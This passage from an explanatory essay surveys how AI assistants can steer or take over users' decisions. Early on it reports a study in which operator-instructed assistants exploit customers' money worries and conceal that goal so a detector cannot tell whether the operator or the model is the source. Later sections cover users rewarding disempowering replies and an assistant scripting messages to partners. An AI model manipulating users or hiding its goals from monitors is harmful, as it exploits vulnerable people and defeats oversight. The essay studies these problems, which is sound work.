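Some models largely avoid this behaviour. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini followed the open goal in 31.3 per cent of replies, but was less likely to use money worries against customers who had them. It advised one such customer not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model tested, was more likely to use money worries against customers, with a gap of 21.6 points.

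A detector trained on such replies recognised exploitative ones with 83 per cent accuracy when it also saw the customer's message, so outsiders could detect some exploitation without seeing the assistant's instructions. But when operators told the assistant to hide its goal, the detector could barely tell whether the exploitation came from the operator or the model itself. Training the detector on several styles of concealment helped considerably. The study used invented customers and only one message and reply per exchange, so it measures what assistants write, not how many people give in.

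### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains two relevant bans. Both cover putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if all of these conditions are met:

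- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban again applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require proof that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

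The Act's preamble adds that a company need not intend the harm, and that harm can build up over time. It also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation. It gives extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable economic situation.

These thresholds exclude a lot. A decoy in a list of vacuum cleaners exploits a mental shortcut that nearly everyone uses, which is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and overspending by £80 is unlikely to count as significant harm. The airline customer comes closer to meeting the thresholds. Being short of money might count as a specific economic situation, and losing $270 is minor for some people but equals a month's food for others. An assistant that talked people out of a second opinion before spinal surgery would come much closer, because the likely harm is serious.

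Harm that builds up over time is harder to prove. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a platform that keeps people scrolling when they would rather stop. A person loses only an hour in one evening, but the lost hours can add up to years over a lifetime.

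## Supporting a user's judgment without taking it over

The techniques that exploit a user's limits can also help the user. A shop can use a default to sell a more expensive vacuum cleaner, and an employer can use one to enrol staff in a pension. Designers who want to help still have to decide how much of the choice to leave to the user.

### Four ways to help with a loan

Suppose someone wants to borrow £6,000 and asks an assistant to compare three offers:

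| Loan | Interest rate (APR) | Monthly payment | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, over three years | 8% | £187 | about £6,740 |
| B, over five years | 8% | £121 | about £7,250 |
| C, over five years | 9.9% | £126 | about £7,560 |

Loan C is worse than loan B because it lasts as long and costs more. The choice between A and B depends on the borrower's budget, because A is about £510 cheaper overall but its monthly payments are £66 higher. A borrower in a hurry may compare only the monthly payments and take B.

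The assistant could decide for the borrower by choosing option A and filling in the application. This requires the least effort from the borrower, and it works well if the assistant knows their income and plans. But if the assistant doesn't know that their working hours change from month to month, it may commit them to payments they can't make.

The assistant could also nudge users. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy to avoid. For example, the assistant might preselect option A and leave option B one click away.

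*Nudging and Boosting* (2017), by Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff, contrasts nudges with boosts, which it describes as fostering people's competence to make their own choices. To boost the borrower's skill, the assistant could teach them to multiply the monthly payment by the number of payments before comparing loans. They could use that rule with the next lender too, but only if they were willing to learn it.

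The last option is friction, which makes people think before they accept advice. For example, the assistant could ask the borrower to pick a loan and give a reason before it recommends one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind, which they call "cognitive forcing", in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

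A nudge can reduce the number of mistakes and still do harm. Suppose loan A is better for 70 borrowers in 100, and the other 30 need loan B because they can't comfortably afford A. In both groups, 40 per cent choose correctly whatever the assistant does. The rest take B if left alone, because its monthly payment is low, or A if the assistant has preselected it. Without a preselection, 42 people end up with the wrong loan. With A preselected, only 18 do, but all 18 have a loan they can't comfortably afford.

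But the 42 would each have lost about £510 without the nudge. The 18 now have payments they will struggle to make, and if this harms each of them by more than about £1,190, the nudge is worse than doing nothing. Choosing A for everyone would put all 30 in the wrong loan. Asking about the borrower's budget first would prevent many of these mistakes, whichever approach the assistant then took.

### Liu's proposals

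Liu proposes several small interventions that an assistant could apply before it shows a reply. They change how the assistant presents the options, and mostly leave the decision to the user. In the loan example, they would work like this:

- **Show a baseline.** The assistant gives the usual interest rate for a loan of this size, so that the borrower can see whether 8 per cent is good.
- **Give gains and losses symmetrically.** It says that A saves £510 overall but takes £66 more each month, and that B leaves £66 more each month but costs £510 more overall.
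- **Flag dominated options.** It points out that C is worse than B, or removes it from the list.
- **Offer a second anchor.** If an advert has quoted 15 per cent, the assistant adds another lender's rate so that the first number does not dominate.

Liu also suggests giving uncertain figures as ranges, and having a second program review drafts for missing baselines or overconfident wording. The article reports no tests of these suggestions, alone or together. Most of the works it cites in support are about the underlying technology. For example, the one cited for the second anchor is about getting language models to combine reasoning with actions such as searches.

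The evidence on related ideas is limited. Liu wants assistants to supply counterexamples, but in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, counterexamples had no clear advantage over confirming examples. Experiments on showing uncertainty have had mixed results.

Flagging dominated options probably needs the least evidence, since nobody has a reason to prefer a loan that is worse in every way. But the assistant has to know every feature that matters. Loan C might allow early repayment without a fee, and removing it could then hide the best loan for someone expecting an inheritance. Offering a second anchor is riskier because the assistant chooses the number and could pull the borrower's judgment too far the other way.

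### Judging an assistant by people's decisions

Liu argues that developers should test whether conversations lead to better decisions, as well as whether the answers are accurate. An assistant could describe all three loans correctly, and the borrower could still choose the wrong one. This is hard to test because a good decision depends on what the borrower wants, which the tester may not know.

Some tests don't require researchers to decide which loan is best for anyone. Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions and compare their choices. Adding C to the list shouldn't change how many people choose A over B, and neither should describing the same costs as savings. Liu proposes such tests for decoys and framing, as well as measuring whether people's confidence matches their accuracy.

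Consistency is not enough, because someone who always takes the lowest monthly payment will pass the decoy test easily and may still pay hundreds of pounds too much. Liu's suggestion of counting repeated queries has a similar weakness, because people stop asking both when they understand and when they give up. A better test for a loan would follow borrowers for a year or two and record missed payments, total costs and whether they would make the same choice again. Such a test is slow and expensive, which may be why most of the experiments on assistants end within an hour.

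### Does satisficing need correcting?

People satisfice when they take the first acceptable option, as a borrower might with a loan and as most people do when choosing dinner. In *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations*, Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied 955 Korean text conversations about food or travel. They used GPT-4 to label the 15,476 utterances, after adjusting its instructions until its labels matched human coders' labels on sample batches.

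People settled for a good-enough option in 41.9 per cent of the conversations and tried to find the best one in 15.7 per cent. The rest were mixed or unclear. People brought in their own preferences and experience far more often than outside facts, and they often narrowed the choice to two options, such as pizza or pasta. They reached a decision in 72.6 per cent of conversations.

Kang and colleagues found that people rarely ruled out options by a feature, such as distance, but that doing so was associated with reaching a decision. When someone did, conversations that ended in a decision outnumbered those that didn't by 6.86 to 1, compared with an average of 2.43 to 1. The higher ratio is based on only about 55 uses, and people may start ruling options out because they are already close to deciding. The researchers suggest that an assistant should offer rules for eliminating options when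 a discussion drags on, and should present options in pairs.

They counted any decision as a success, whether or not it was a good one. A quick agreement on pasta is usually good enough, since a better dinner would rarely be worth another half-hour of discussion. For a loan, ten more minutes could save £510. An assistant that hurried the borrower into deciding would be solving the wrong problem, and one that showed only B and C would make B look like the obvious choice.

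Even in the loan example, stopping early can be reasonable. A borrower who takes the first loan under £130 a month has a workable rule but uses the wrong figure. If they looked instead for the first loan with payments under £200 and less than £1,000 in interest, they would find loan A and could stop there. The assistant can suggest a better standard without asking anyone to compare every loan on the market.

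In the same conversations, only 1.9 per cent of responses rejected something explicitly, while 22.5 per cent did so indirectly, for example by suggesting something else. If people are as indirect with assistants, a borrower who changes the subject after a recommendation may be refusing it. An assistant that took anything short of a clear "no" as consent would then miss most refusals.

### What happens when the help stops

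One way to distinguish a boost from other kinds of help is to test users without the assistant. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, did this with 67 people at the MIT Media Lab. Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

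The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. But accuracy on the new items at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all the decline was on fake items, with little change on real ones.

These results are weaker evidence of lost skill than they seem. Each session also began with an unaided test, and a lasting loss of skill should have lowered those scores too. They were 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the plausible range ran from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The sharper drop at the end of sessions may reflect tiredness, or a habit of relying on the chatbot that wore off within two weeks.

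The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. The researchers split just 49 news items between the sessions, so a harder set in week 4 could also have lowered scores. The results give good reason to think that people didn't learn to spot fake news, but the evidence that they got worse at it is only tentative.

People were poor judges of whether they had learned. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 people as "progressive learners", who began doubtful and later said the chatbot had taught them something. One said they had learned to cross-check sources. Developers therefore can't rely on users' own reports to find out whether a boost has worked.

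The chatbot was built to persuade, and one built to teach might have done better. When it asked guiding questions in conversations about fake items, people tended to do slightly worse during the discussion but better afterwards. The correlation with later accuracy was only 0.29, and it was one of dozens the researchers calculated, so it could easily be a coincidence. Adding friction didn't reliably help, and asking people how confident they were was associated with lower accuracy afterwards (a correlation of −0.42), although the researchers didn't assign these strategies at random.

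Rani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth. Such a correction can last without making people better at judging the next claim. Rani and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors who had used an AI tool to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without the tool.

Some lost skills don't matter much. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers a person only if they need it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Losing the ability to tell real news from fake is therefore worse than forgetting how to add up loan payments when you always have a calculator, because people see most news without an assistant's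 help.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, looked for signs that Claude was taking over people's judgment. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A borrower would be disempowered if the assistant wrongly convinced them that loan C was the cheapest, talked them into thinking all debt was shameful, or wrote to the lender for them and asked for terms they didn't want.

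A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort beliefs, such as by confirming a delusion. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer.

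Rates varied widely around the average, depending on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. In some relationship conversations, users asked what to send a partner, received a complete script with instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next one.

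The researchers also found signs of resulting harm. People had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and regretted acting on the assistant's advice in 0.018 per cent. Some who had sent messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because the researchers could count a case only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

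The ratings could also be wrong in the other direction. When Claude called someone's partner abusive, the model rating the conversation could not check whether that was true. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a person's, but there were only four levels, so it may often have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to take over more decisions, just as it can learn to flatter. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. They acknowledge that the ratings may instead show that people simply like to defer. They argue that deferring isn't harmful as long as people's beliefs stay accurate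 and their choices still fit their values.

### The paternalism objection

If people like to hand over decisions, an assistant that makes them think first may be overriding their wishes for their own good. The objection can be set out in steps:

1. Adults may make choices that mainly affect themselves, including bad ones.
2. An assistant that steers, delays or withholds an answer for the user's own good puts its judgment, or its developer's, in place of theirs.
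3. The assistant often can't tell a mistake from an unusual preference.
4. The user has usually not agreed to this treatment.

On this view, the assistant should answer what people ask and leave the rest to them. The borrower may have good reasons for wanting B that are none of the assistant's business.

Specific consent directly answers the objection that the assistant is taking over the user's judgment. Someone who says "stop me if I'm about to do something stupid" has asked the assistant to intervene. Accepting the terms of service is much weaker consent, since few people read them. When a decision comes up, the assistant can ask something like "Do you want my pick, or shall we work it out together?" If someone choosing a loan wants a pick, the assistant should give one and show the total costs next to it.

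Settings let users choose once, instead of every time, whether to get a recommendation right away or have to decide for themselves first. A user might want quick recommendations for restaurants but have to decide first when money is involved. However, people who never open the settings will get whatever the developer chose, so the default effect applies to the settings too. A user may also turn on the requirement to decide first when calm, then want it off when tempted. They could choose in advance to wait a day before they can turn it off, which would bind them only to a rule they had set.

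Another reply is that help is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Most people would endorse using a calculator for the loan, but someone who says "it wasn't me" about a message the assistant wrote doesn't endorse that help. By this standard, a thumbs-up isn't enough, because people can approve of a reply at the time and regret it later.

The assistant has to guess what the person would think on reflection, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't be determined from behaviour alone. A developer could defend almost any steering by claiming that users would want it if they thought harder. One safeguard would be to tell borrowers afterwards that the assistant put A first, explain why, and count how many object. If a nudge stops working or annoys people once they know about it, they probably don't endorse it.

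Thaler and Sunstein's best-known reply is that nobody can present options without influencing the choice, because one of the loans has to be listed first. That is true, but it doesn't justify every kind of steering. The assistant can ask what matters most to the borrower and sort the loans by that. The order still influences the choice, but it doesn't rely on anyone else's idea of what is good for the borrower.

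The objection is strong against hidden nudges and refusing a direct answer, but weak against telling the borrower the total cost of each loan, since they can ignore the figure. Most of Liu's proposals are like giving the total cost, but removing options from the list without saying so is not.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

AI developers have to settle some of these questions in advance, and two developers have published detailed accounts of how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its root rules. OpenAI's other rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and a user can override them without mentioning them. For example, a borrower who wants a one-line answer can ask for it. OpenAI puts as many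 instructions as it can at this lowest level to "avoid being paternalistic".

Anthropic leaves more to the assistant's judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it asks Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests, without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally respect their choice.

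Anthropic considers it acceptable for someone to rely on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection, so a person who asks for code doesn't need a lesson on how to write it. If they have said they want to improve their own skills, Claude should help with that instead. If they rely on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

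OpenAI's main rule on dependence is firmer but narrower. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" in October 2025, which discourages language or behaviour that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It is a root rule, so users can't switch it off even if they want a companion that encourages them to stay in. The rule doesn't obviously cover someone who isn't lonely but now asks ChatGPT before every financial decision.

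Both companies want their assistants to be candid. Anthropic asks Claude to be tactful in how it tells the truth but rules out even white lies. OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty and give users what they need to make informed decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of the Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it, so these documents are better evidence of what the companies intend than of what users get.

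Neither company fully resolves what an assistant should do when respecting a user's choice conflicts with protecting their judgment. Suppose the borrower comes back every month and says, "Just tell me what to do with my money." OpenAI's emphasis on users' freedom favours answering. Under Anthropic's test, the response depends on whether the borrower would be glad, in a few years, to have handed over the decisions, which Claude would have to guess from a few messages.

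A conflict between the user and a business is harder still. Suppose a lender builds its own assistant on one of these models and tells it to promote B. OpenAI ranks the lender's instructions above the borrower's, and notes that the borrower may never see the lender's instructions. It bans manipulation in every product, but only encourages outside developers to follow the transparency promises it makes for ChatGPT. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users, but doesn't let them turn Claude against those users.

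Listing B first and giving only its monthly payment could fall on either side of those lines. OpenAI expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose those users to competitors. That check works poorly here, because a borrower who never learns that A was £510 cheaper has no reason to try another lender.
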